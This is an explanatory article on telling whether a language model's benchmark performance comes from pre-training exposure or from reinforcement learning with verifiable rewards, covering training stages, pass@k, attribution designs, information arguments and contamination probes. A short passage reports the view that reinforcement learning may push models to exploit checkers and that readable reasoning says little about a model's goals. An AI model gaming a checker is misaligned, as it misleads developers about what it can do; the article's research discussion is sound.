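# Recall from pre-training or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: how to tell which explains a model's task performance

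## How pre-training and reinforcement learning each teach a model a task

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train the model in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. Later stages use smaller, more selective sets of text. Since late 2024, developers of leading models have also relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

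A finished model may do well at competition mathematics because its training text included the problems, or thousands like them. RLVR may instead have built the skill, or made a skill the model had already learned from text more reliable. Which explanation is right affects how well the model should do on unpublished problems and what a developer gets for money spent on each stage of training.

We can follow one small competition-style problem through training: find the remainder when 7²²² is divided by 100. Since 7⁴ = 2401 leaves a remainder of 1, the remainders repeat every four powers. The exponent 222 is two more than a multiple of four, so 7²²² leaves the same remainder as 7², which is 49.

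### The stages that use text

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, provides the fullest public record of what happens to such a problem. Its developers released the data for every stage of training and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pre-training run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Part of the mathematics came from FineMath, a collection of educational web pages with a cut-off of September 2024.

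If our problem was on one of those pages, a worked solution probably followed it. In pre-training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true token, and each update adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that loss. The update therefore raises the probability of the question's wording, the remark about 2401 and the final "49" alike. Training on a page once may have little effect, but pages recur in the training data. The Olmo 3 pipeline deliberately repeated the web pages it rated best, up to seven times.

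Mid-training continues next-token prediction on selected text, which may include variants of a test problem. Ettinger and colleagues had another model rewrite mathematical web pages, which gave 5.6 billion tokens. They also took the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and generated 100 similar ones for each, with solutions in code and conversational discussions of them. In a short trial that mixed this second dataset with web text in equal parts, the model's MATH score rose by 13.2 points. None of this requires a leaked test question, and a model trained this way might see many problems like the one about 7²²² without seeing that exact problem.

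Mid-training text now also includes long worked reasoning written by other models. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training stage of about 60 billion tokens, with roughly 40% of the budget on logic and reasoning. A "base model" is the model after pre-training and any mid-training, before fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a base model in 2026 may have been trained on a lot of step-by-step problem solving.

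Supervised fine-tuning comes next and trains the model to imitate example answers. For much of its mathematics data, Olmo 3 used 16 solutions per problem from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. With two passes over the data, the model could imitate a full solution to the same problem 32 times. Unlike pre-training, fine-tuning normally masks the prompt, so that only the tokens of the response count towards the penalty, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A model may therefore finish this stage remembering the solution to a problem well, even though it never practised predicting the problem's wording.

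Many developers then add preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) sums up the later stages by saying that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste against a learned judge, and RLVR teaches judgment against a program. "Form" seems too modest a description of Olmo 3's fine-tuning, which used more than 750,000 worked examples from its largest mathematics source alone.

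### The stage that uses rewards

In RLVR, the model gets only the problem. It samples a group of rollouts, each a complete attempt with its own reasoning and final answer. In Olmo 3, a rule-based program compares each final answer with a stored reference answer, using algebra software to recognize equivalent expressions, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The model never sees the reference answer, and no reference solution is needed.

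Suppose the model makes eight attempts at our problem and two of them end in 49. The average reward is 0.25. Olmo 3 scores each rollout by its advantage, which is its own reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and G is the number of rollouts in the group. The two correct rollouts each get an advantage of +0.75, and the six wrong ones get −0.25. Every token in a rollout takes that rollout's advantage, so the update makes the tokens of correct attempts more probable and those of wrong attempts less probable. A clipping rule limits these changes. The original form of this method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always solves or nearly always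 misses. With one success in eight, dividing would roughly triple the weight on the one correct attempt.

Because the checker reads only the final answer, it can't distinguish a rollout that finds the cycle of four from one that makes mistakes in the argument but reaches 49 by luck, or from one that retrieves "49" from a partly memorized web page and writes plausible reasoning around it. All three earn +0.75, so RLVR can strengthen recall of an answer as readily as the method for working it out.

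If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore filter problems by how often the model solves them. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per problem before the run and removed problems with a pass rate above 62.5%. Lambert reports that many developers keep only problems the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. RLVR therefore mostly trains the model on problems it already solves sometimes. Progress on easier problems can bring harder ones within reach later in the run, so the model's starting ability doesn't set a fixed limit on what it can learn.

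### Seeing a solution and being rewarded for one

Training on text can make a particular solution more likely whether or not the model would ever have written it, while RLVR can only reweight what the model itself produces. If an official solution to our problem used an unusual trick that the model would find once in a trillion attempts, a few passes of training on that solution could teach the model the trick. During RLVR, the model would almost certainly never produce it, so there would be nothing to reward. Many of the tests for telling the stages apart rely on this difference. For example, if a model reproduces the odd phrasing of a published solution, it more likely learned that solution from text.

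One complication is that the reward carries some information about the answer, though none about the official solution. According to Lambert, fine-tuning usually makes one or two passes over its data, while RLVR may make hundreds or thousands over the same few problems. A model that happens to give the correct answer, 49, early in such a run could learn to repeat it for that prompt, whether or not it learns the method.

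The second complication is that developers interleave the stages in practice. According to Lambert, DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight model that popularized RLVR, went through a large reinforcement learning run, then fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, mostly filtered outputs of that run, and then more reinforcement learning. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models with RLVR and then transferring their skills into a single final model. A model can therefore have imitated many solutions that RLVR produced elsewhere, even if it was never shown a solution during RLVR.

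### Four ways to get the answer right

*Item recall* means answering a particular problem by retrieving its answer or solution from text seen in training. For example, suppose a model correctly answers that 7²²² leaves a remainder of 49 when divided by 100. If it still answers 49 when the exponent changes to 223, which leaves a remainder of 43, it is probably recalling the item.

*Task familiarity* is skill at a type of task gained from training text, without having seen the particular problem. A model that has never seen 7²²² but has read hundreds of questions about last digits may go straight to the repeating cycle, and it will also get 7²²³ right. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) illustrates the idea with GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. A model that has seen three such problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000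 may solve the next by something like "muscle memory". The paper distinguishes this from the more severe case in which the training data included the test questions themselves or near-duplicates.

Nwadike and colleagues call that case memorization, and the term requires near-exact reproduction of text. Item recall is a little broader, since a model can retrieve a solution and reword it. They also rank familiarity below reasoning proper. The distinction can be useful even to someone who rejects that ranking because human competitors train largely on old problems.

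*RL-trained skill* is performance on a type of task that the model would lack without RLVR on that task or similar ones. Suppose a base model tries to multiply out large powers and always fails. After RLVR on number theory problems, starting with small exponents, it looks for cycles and solves the problems, while a copy without that training does not. The definition depends on a comparison with such a copy, which usually doesn't exist. If a model learns a method by imitating the outputs of an RL-trained model, as in Olmo 3's fine-tuning, that counts as task familiarity, because the model learned the method from text.

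*Elicitation* is training that makes a model more reliably use an ability it already has. Here the base model finds the cycle in 2 of 50 attempts, and in the rest it rambles or gets the format wrong. After RLVR, it finds the cycle in 45 of 50 attempts, using the same method.

Lambert favours elicitation as a picture of post-training in general, meaning all training after pre-training. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the post-training and left most of the pre-training unchanged. New post-training data can teach as well as elicit, so the example doesn't show which happened. Lambert expects the elicitation view to hold mainly for lighter post-training. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pre-training its base model, and the share used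 for reinforcement learning has been growing.

How much RLVR appears to add also depends on the training that came before it. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 57.6% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) after fine-tuning on worked solutions, 62.7% after preference tuning and 64.6% after RLVR. The gain from RLVR is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. RLVR lowered the model's score on the 2024 exam from 74.6% to 71.6%, but raised its score on a test of following precise instructions from 75.9% to 88.2%. If the developers had skipped the worked solutions, RLVR would have had more room to improve the model's mathematics.

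### Measuring success over several attempts

Describing the difference between 2 successes in 50 and 45 in 50 requires a measure that separates what a model can do from what it does reliably. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@100 measures how likely the model is to produce at least one correct answer in 100 attempts.

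To estimate it, an evaluator samples n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number c that are correct. The unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts every possible set of k attempts from the n, and the numerator counts the sets made up entirely of wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts drawn from the sample all fail. (If fewer than k attempts were wrong, the numerator is zero and the estimate is 1.)

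If a model gets 3 of 10 attempts right and k = 5, then C(7, 5) = 21 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible sets of 5 attempts contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Plugging the observed success rate of 0.3 into 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83. For k above 1, this simpler formula gives estimates that are too low on average, because random errors in the observed rate don't cancel out when the formula raises 1 minus that rate to a power.

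Large values of k can make a weak model look strong. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.02 and a pass@100 of about 0.87. In RLVR with eight rollouts per group, the same calculation gives that model only about a 15% chance of producing a correct attempt to reinforce. Researchers disagree about how to interpret changes in pass@k after RLVR.

### Why outsiders can't look the answer up

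Searching a model's training data for a problem could show which stage it appeared in, but outsiders don't have the data for most models. Lambert lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025 and marks 16 as releasing no training data. Even when developers publish their RLVR problems, they may not release the data from earlier stages. Ettinger and colleagues observed in December 2025 that all the leading open work on RLVR methods had started from models whose pre-training or mid-training data was secret.

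Developers seldom explain why they don't disclose their training data, but some reasons are easy to infer. Good data is scarce and gives developers an advantage over competitors. Licensing is also a problem. Ettinger and colleagues regenerated one mathematics dataset because the original, made with Meta's Llama models, carried extra restrictions. Developers also use benchmark scores as marketing, and they gain little by documenting which benchmarks resemble their training data.

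Some developers may not fully know what their own training data contains. Contamination, the presence of test problems, their answers or close paraphrases in training data, often happens by accident. For instance, a crawler may pick up a benchmark from a public page, or users may paste its questions into a chatbot whose logs later become training text. Even Olmo 3's developers concentrated their search for benchmark questions on mid-training and the stage after it, reasoning that models memorize most strongly near the end of training.

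## What each explanation predicts, and why a high score fits both

Without the training data, an outsider has to infer the cause of a model's performance from its behavior. Suppose a model scores 75% on a set of number theory problems like the one about 7²²². Item recall, task familiarity and RL-trained skill could each produce that score, which is why Nwadike and colleagues call benchmark accuracy an "underdetermined" proxy for reasoning. To distinguish these explanations, we need observations for which they predict different results.

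### Where the predictions differ

The table takes each explanation in its pure form, as if it were the only reason for the model's score.

| Observation | Item recall | Task familiarity | RL-trained skill | Which predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded problem | Accuracy falls, unless the stored solution survives rewording | Little change | Little change | Familiarity and RL-trained skill; all three if the rewording is light |
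| New problem of the same type | Large fall | Little change | Little change | Familiarity and RL-trained skill |
| Unfamiliar type of problem | Low accuracy | Low accuracy | Usually low, but higher if RLVR taught a general habit such as checking | Often all three |
| Base model's accuracy | High on the same items | Well above chance, at least over many attempts | Near zero | Recall and familiarity |
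| Verbatim reproduction of the problem or its published solution | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Familiarity and RL-trained skill |

Testing a model on new problems can reveal item recall, but it can't separate familiarity from RL-trained skill, because a model that has learned the method will do well wherever it learned it. Only the base model's accuracy can separate those two, and it can mislead. If the model learned the method from worked solutions during supervised fine-tuning, the base model will fail even though the skill came from text. Elicitation predicts that the base model will have a low pass@1 and a high pass@k, so the conclusion also depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

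A model can also train on the exact test questions and score almost as well on new ones. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, with worked answers from a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the questions used in training and to 87.3% on the other half. The gap between the two halves, which is the usual sign of recall, was less than one point. Training on reworded versions of the questions raised accuracy about as much as training on exact copies.

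The result was different on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. Training on exact copies of half the exercises raised accuracy from 46.4% to 63.0% on that half but only to 48.8% on the other, as item recall predicts. When the copies were reworded, accuracy was 55.1% on the copied half and 53.6% on the other. So a gap between seen and unseen problems is good evidence of recall, but a model that shows no gap may still have seen the test.

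Results on unfamiliar types of problem are hard to interpret because nobody can say in advance how far a skill should transfer. After the training on MuSR, scores on a related detective-story benchmark stayed at about 28%, but random guessing would give about 24%, so the benchmark was a weak test of transfer. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised the score on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Neither experiment used RLVR, so a gain on a related benchmark doesn't show that a skill came from rewards.

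One model can show signs of both kinds of training. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show …*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. They compared tasks that are common on the internet with rare variants, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Older models did far worse on some of the rare variants. o1 scored 100% on ordinary acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones, though it used many more tokens on the second-letter ones. Its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher still ranged from 47% when the hidden message was an improbable string of words to 92% when it was a probable one. Next-token training would explain that sensitivity to probable text, and reinforcement learning would naturally explain the better results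 on rare variants. But o1 differed from the older models in many undisclosed ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### Attribution as a two-by-two design

The question is clearer with four hypothetical copies of one model. Two were pre-trained on text that included the task, and two on text that didn't. One copy in each pair was then trained on the task with RLVR. The accuracies below are invented for illustration.

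| | No RLVR on the task | RLVR on the task | Gain from RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure in text | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Exposure in text | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
| **Gain from exposure** | 10 points | 30 points | |

Exposure is worth 10 points without RLVR and 30 points with it. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

(75 − 45) − (30 − 20) = 20 points

The full gain, from 20% to 75%, is 55 points. Exposure alone adds 10 points and RLVR alone adds 25. The other 20 appear only when the model has had both, and the four scores don't determine how to divide them between the two stages. Counting exposure first, because pre-training comes first, gives it 10 points and RLVR the remaining 45. Starting from the RLVR-only copy instead gives RLVR 25 and exposure 30. The Shapley value from game theory averages the two orders, which gives exposure 20 and RLVR 35, but this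 split is only a convention.

More specific questions have definite answers. If a model's pre-training data already described the task, its developer can expect RLVR to add 45 points. An evaluator who suspects that the finished model benefited from this exposure can ask how much lower it would have scored without it, and the answer is 30 points. The two answers add up to 75, more than the whole gain, because both include the 20 points of interaction.

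The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Epidemiologists have the same problem when two factors both raise the risk of a disease. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting such studies, distinguishes an additive model, which uses differences in risk, from a multiplicative one, which uses ratios. In our example, exposure multiplies accuracy by 1.5 without RLVR, and RLVR multiplies it by 2.25 without exposure. If the two effects multiplied, the copy with both would score 20% × 1.5 × 2.25 = 67.5%, only a little below its actual score of 75%. According to the guide, neither model points to a particular mechanism. Here too, an interaction of 20 points fits elicitation, but it would also fit RLVR teaching a new skill that needs facts from text.

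The copy with RLVR but no exposure is the most informative of the four. A score of 20% would mean that RLVR adds nothing without the text, as pure elicitation predicts, while a score of 75% would mean that exposure adds nothing to a model that has had RLVR. Outsiders can normally test only the copy of a commercial model that has had both. If the developer also releases the base model, testing it can supply the 30% score, but both copies without exposure are still missing. Researchers who train their own small models can test all four copies. They may need a third level of exposure, because exposure to the test problems is a different treatment from exposure to similar ones.

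### Why comparing existing models doesn't fill the gaps

The missing cells are hard to find among existing models and tasks, because tasks with high pre-training exposure also tend to be used for RLVR. Competition mathematics has decades of solutions online, and its short answers are easy to check, so it is attractive to train on. Toby Ord pointed out in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the mathematics and software tasks on which reasoning models had improved so much were the ones that labs had chosen for extra training. A newly invented puzzle with an automatic checker would separate the two factors, but it would differ from competition mathematics in other ways.

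Mid-training makes the overlap worse because developers choose its data with the later RLVR in mind. According to Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, mid-training serves partly to make the model succeed often enough for RLVR to have something to reward, and to leave RLVR with only a small change to make. A developer planning RLVR on a task therefore has a reason to put similar material into mid-training first. Such material can also enter through distillation, in which one model imitates another's outputs, as with the QwQ-32B solutions in Olmo 3's fine-tuning. Treating either mid-training or distillation as a separate factor doubles the number of cells to eight.

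Model size and date change along with everything else. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect of date in 56 base models, using GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the compute used in pre-training, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant c marks where scores begin to rise above chance, and α is the slope after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After every model was fine-tuned on the same task-related data, the advantage shrank to half a point on both tests.

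That suggests the newer models had had more practice at these tasks. Models with more pre-training compute still scored higher after heavy fine-tuning (about 600,000 examples for mathematics), so the fine-tuning hadn't hidden every other difference between the models. Memorized test questions are an unlikely explanation, because on two other benchmarks the newer models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, the format of MMLU. All 56 were base models, so the 19-point gain on GSM8K arose without RLVR. Anyone comparing older models without RLVR to newer ones with it could easily have credited RLVR with a gain of that size.

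*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reports Li and Flanigan's finding that OpenAI models did significantly better on benchmarks published before the model's release than on later ones, after controlling for difficulty. Publication dates alone can't show whether the models had seen the older test items or just more problems of the same kind.

### The argument from information

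If existing models can't settle the question, we might be able to work out from theory how much each stage can teach. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in July 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, by which he means pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. His main theoretical reason is that RLVR provides far less information than imitation does for the same amount of computing.

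A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit per rollout. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result carries one bit when p is 0.5. In the earlier example, where the model solved the 7²²² problem in two of eight attempts, it carries about 0.81 bits per rollout, or 6.5 bits for all eight. At a pass rate of 1%, it carries only 0.08 bits per rollout. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares this, in *bits per sample*, with being told the right answer, which carries −log₂ p bits. For an answer the model gives 1% of the time, that is 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as the pass/fail result.

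RLVR also provides little information per token because rollouts are long. Ord estimates that a token of pre-training text provides about 3 bits of new information for most of training. A 10,000-token rollout that ends in a single pass or fail provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, a gap of about 30,000-fold. For tasks that take a million tokens, the gap is in the millions. Generating tokens also takes more compute than processing existing text, so the gap is even wider per unit of compute. Using estimates like these, Byrnes suggests that if RLVR took half of a model's training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

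Ord cautions that such figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn less from either source. A reward for partial success would also carry more than one bit. Byrnes then infers that 0.01% of the information produces about 0.01% of the change in the model's weights, unless the learning rates are very different. This inference is even shakier, because a single pass/fail bit adjusts the probability of every token in the rollout and can therefore cause a large update.

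Byrnes also offers a measure based on success rates. In his example, a random model would complete a task once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, imitation raises the success rate to 0.1%, and RLVR then raises it to 90%. By this measure, imitation has supplied about 322 bits of selection and RLVR about 10. The numbers are made up, and Byrnes accepts that going from 0.1% to 90% matters enormously in practice. The measure counts everything imitation contributes, down to the ability to write grammatical sentences, which is reasonable for describing where the whole model came from. It is much less useful for explaining why one model beats another on a mathematics exam, since both can write sentences.

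*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) gives a firmer result on how much RLVR depends on the base model. The result applies to a simplified language model in which training changes only the final layer. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, the paper's method can reduce its error to ε with a number of reward checks that grows roughly as 1/α + 1/ε. That number is manageable for a response the base model finds once in 50 attempts. If the base model does no better than guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Rewarding correct intermediate steps avoids this exponential growth.

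The proof assumes that only one exact response is correct. Real mathematics problems usually have many acceptable solutions, which makes an early success more likely. But the result still suggests why the interaction in the two-by-two design might be large. Training on text can raise the success rate enough that RLVR has correct responses to reinforce. RLVR could then produce a large gain in accuracy while supplying only a small amount of information.

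### Replies to the argument

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a few bits can matter. Using reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters added to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with about 7.6 billion parameters, raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Those 13 parameters occupy 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and fine-tuning reached 84%.

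Twenty-six bytes are too few to store much knowledge of arithmetic. The added parameters adjusted the model along directions taken from its existing weights, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. Some of the gain may also come from following the expected answer format. A separate comparison in the same paper gives the untrained model 88.2% on GSM8K, so its baseline depends heavily on the test setup. In that comparison, training 13 parameters on harder mathematics raised the average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training the whole model raised it to 55.2%. Answer format is unlikely to explain all of that gain. The experiment is good evidence for elicitation, and it also shows that counting bits is a poor way to predict how much a score will improve.

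A second reply is that most of what pre-training teaches is irrelevant to the task. Millidge once found the information argument convincing, but couldn't reconcile it with how quickly reinforcement learning improves language models, sometimes within ten updates. His explanation, which he calls speculative, is that all the information in a pass/fail reward is about whether the model solved the problem, whereas in pre-training the few tokens relevant to solving it are mixed with a huge number that aren't. He also points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful solutions works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it provides a training signal on every token. If bits per token determined how much a model improves, fine-tuning should work much better than reinforcement learning.

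Millidge still accepts much of the original argument, including that RLVR can move a model only a short way from its starting point and couldn't teach it a language from scratch. He adds that a small change in a large model's parameters can change its behaviour a lot. His disagreement with Byrnes is therefore smaller than it first appears, because Millidge is explaining why RLVR works so well, while Byrnes is explaining where most of the finished model's knowledge came from.

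The third reply is that developers still spend heavily on RLVR, which would be odd if it contributed almost nothing. Byrnes repeats a guess that RLVR takes about 20% of training compute and says the true share could be above half. But spending depends on how much the next dollar improves the model. After trillions of tokens, more pre-training brings small improvements, so RLVR can be a better use of money even if pre-training supplied nearly everything the model knows. Byrnes says companies pay for RLVR because imitation can't produce the same improvement unless another model already has the skill to copy.

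### What depends on the answer

The practical difference between the explanations is clearest on tasks that a developer hasn't trained the model to do. Pre-training covers a very wide range of subjects, so a better score in one used to be a fair sign of improvement in others. Ord expects this to weaken as RLVR grows, because RLVR's gains should concentrate on the tasks that developers reward. Millidge agrees that gains from RLVR don't carry over very far, but argues that gains from pre-training don't either, and only seem to because pre-training includes practice at so many things. On either view, a model's score in competition mathematics is weak evidence of how well it will draft contracts, especially if that score came mainly from RLVR.

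According to Byrnes, models should be good at tasks with plenty of human work to learn from insofar as their ability comes from imitation, and at tasks where a program can check the result insofar as it comes from RLVR. Software debugging has both, so a high score there fits either explanation. A task with a reliable checker and almost no human examples would show what RLVR can do without much help from text. Byrnes considers it an open question whether RLVR could master such a task.

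The distinction also matters because RLVR affects how a model behaves. Byrnes expects imitation to keep a model's conduct roughly within the human range, and reinforcement learning to push it towards getting a high score by any available means. He treats readable reasoning as a sign that RLVR has changed today's models only modestly, because the reward usually ignores the reasoning and so does nothing to keep it in plain English. Readable reasoning is some evidence against a complete transformation, but weaker evidence about a model's goals, since RLVR could change which plan the model follows while leaving every step in ordinary words. A model might also need very little information to learn to exploit the checker. Byrnes thinks RLVR's comparatively small contribution has already caused obvious problems of this kind.

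## Finding the task in the training text or in the model's memory

To find out whether a model has seen a particular test, researchers look for traces of the test problems in the model's outputs or, for the few models with open training data, in the data itself. Estimates of how much a model learns in each training stage overall can't show this. A clear trace is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't by itself show whether the exposure produced the score or at which stage it happened.

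### The partial-prompt test

The simplest probe gives a model the first part of a published problem and checks whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used it to investigate why training with random rewards had raised one model family's mathematics scores but not another's. The test has four steps:

1. Cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length.
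2. Give the model only the opening, as plain text, and let it continue, always taking the most probable next token.
3. Compare the continuation with the missing text. The exact-match rate is the share of problems for which the two are identical.
4. Check whether the continuation also contains the correct final answer, although the model never received the whole question.

One problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, is to count the integers n > 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and reached the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B continued the same opening with a different question about divisors. Nothing in the opening hints at 2²⁴, so it's hard to see how Qwen could have produced it unless the problem was in its training data.

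Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized for mathematics, reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama reproduced 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which was released after both models, Qwen reproduced none of the problems and answered 2% correctly, compared with 1% for Llama. The table gives exact-match rates for all three opening lengths.

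| Benchmark | Model | 80% of problem given | 60% given | 40% given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2% | 21.2% | 8.2% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
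| LiveMathBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

Some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each problem, both models completed 5% of LiveMathBench, so a few matches on an old benchmark are weak evidence of recall without a comparison like this one. Qwen could hardly complete any of MinervaMath, which dates from 2022, so a model won't necessarily recall a benchmark that has been public for years.

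The answer rate is harder to interpret than the exact-match rate, because a model that has completed the question can then solve it in the ordinary way. Qwen's two rates on MATH-500 are almost equal. Wu and colleagues found that many of the correct responses contained coherent reasoning, and even Python code that was never run. They suggest that the training text included worked solutions, but a model that had memorized only the question could have written the same thing. The test therefore shows that Qwen had learned the wording of many MATH-500 problems, but not how often it had also learned the answers.

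The test can give some evidence of the training stage at which the model saw the problems. Wu and colleagues attribute the exposure to pre-training, but the mathematics version of Qwen completed far more problems than the general version (54.6% against 21.2%). This suggests that much of the memory came from later training on mathematical text, which would count as mid-training. Fine-tuning and RLVR are less likely sources, since neither normally trains a model to predict the wording of a problem.

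For the same reason, the test may miss exposure in those later stages. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment on a model that was fine-tuned on benchmark problems and then trained with reinforcement learning. It measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a problem from the training data scores higher on the test than a problem that wasn't in the data, so 50% is chance. Averaged over six benchmarks, the partial-prompt test reached only about 53% after fine-tuning and 54 to 55% after reinforcement learning, so it was already failing to detect the exposure before reinforcement learning began.

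### Letting the model continue past the question

The partial-prompt test supplies part of the item, which leaves room for guessing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), from the group GAIR, describes a test that supplies none of it. The researchers gave a base model a few solved examples and one test question, as evaluators normally do, but let it keep writing after it had answered. Base models tend to continue with more questions in the same format. The researchers counted a test item as leaked if the model wrote out the entire question, its options and its reference answer, and none of this was in the prompt. The text had to match exactly, except for capitalization and spacing.

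Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval's programming problems with their reference code. It did the same for 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. In one run it continued through HumanEval in order and reproduced the original's typo "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9.1% of HumanEval, 0.8% of GSM8K and none of GPQA. The only plausible explanation for ERNIE's results is that its training data included the test sets.

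Even a strict matching rule produces some false positives. All four models in the study reproduced 12% to 15% of WinoGrande, including two with few matches elsewhere. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence in its prompt can often write the other without having memorized it.

The rule also misses a lot. ERNIE's rate was only 6.1% on HumanEval+, which uses essentially the same problems as HumanEval but has different reference code. None of the four models reproduced any MATH-500 items. They may never have seen MATH-500, or they may have seen its problems scattered through other collections, where one problem wouldn't normally be followed by the next one in the test file. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* itself warns that zero matches don't prove that the training data is clean.

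To estimate how much leaked items contributed, the GAIR researchers marked them all wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. But this adjustment assumes that the model would have failed every leaked item without exposure. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.66%, and a model of this kind could surely solve more than 4% of those short exercises without having seen them. The 16.6-point drop is therefore better read as the most that recall of the detected items could have added.

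### Probing for known software fixes

Software benchmarks give a model more to recall, since each task has a history outside the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects, and the original human fixes are public. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and its change must pass tests that it can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit run with GPT-5. GPT-5 received a task's ID, description, reference fix and tests, then had 15 turns to elicit information about the task from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could change the instructions and the prompt, or write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the reply contained. In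 the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much about the task, and OpenAI staff reviewed the examples before publication.

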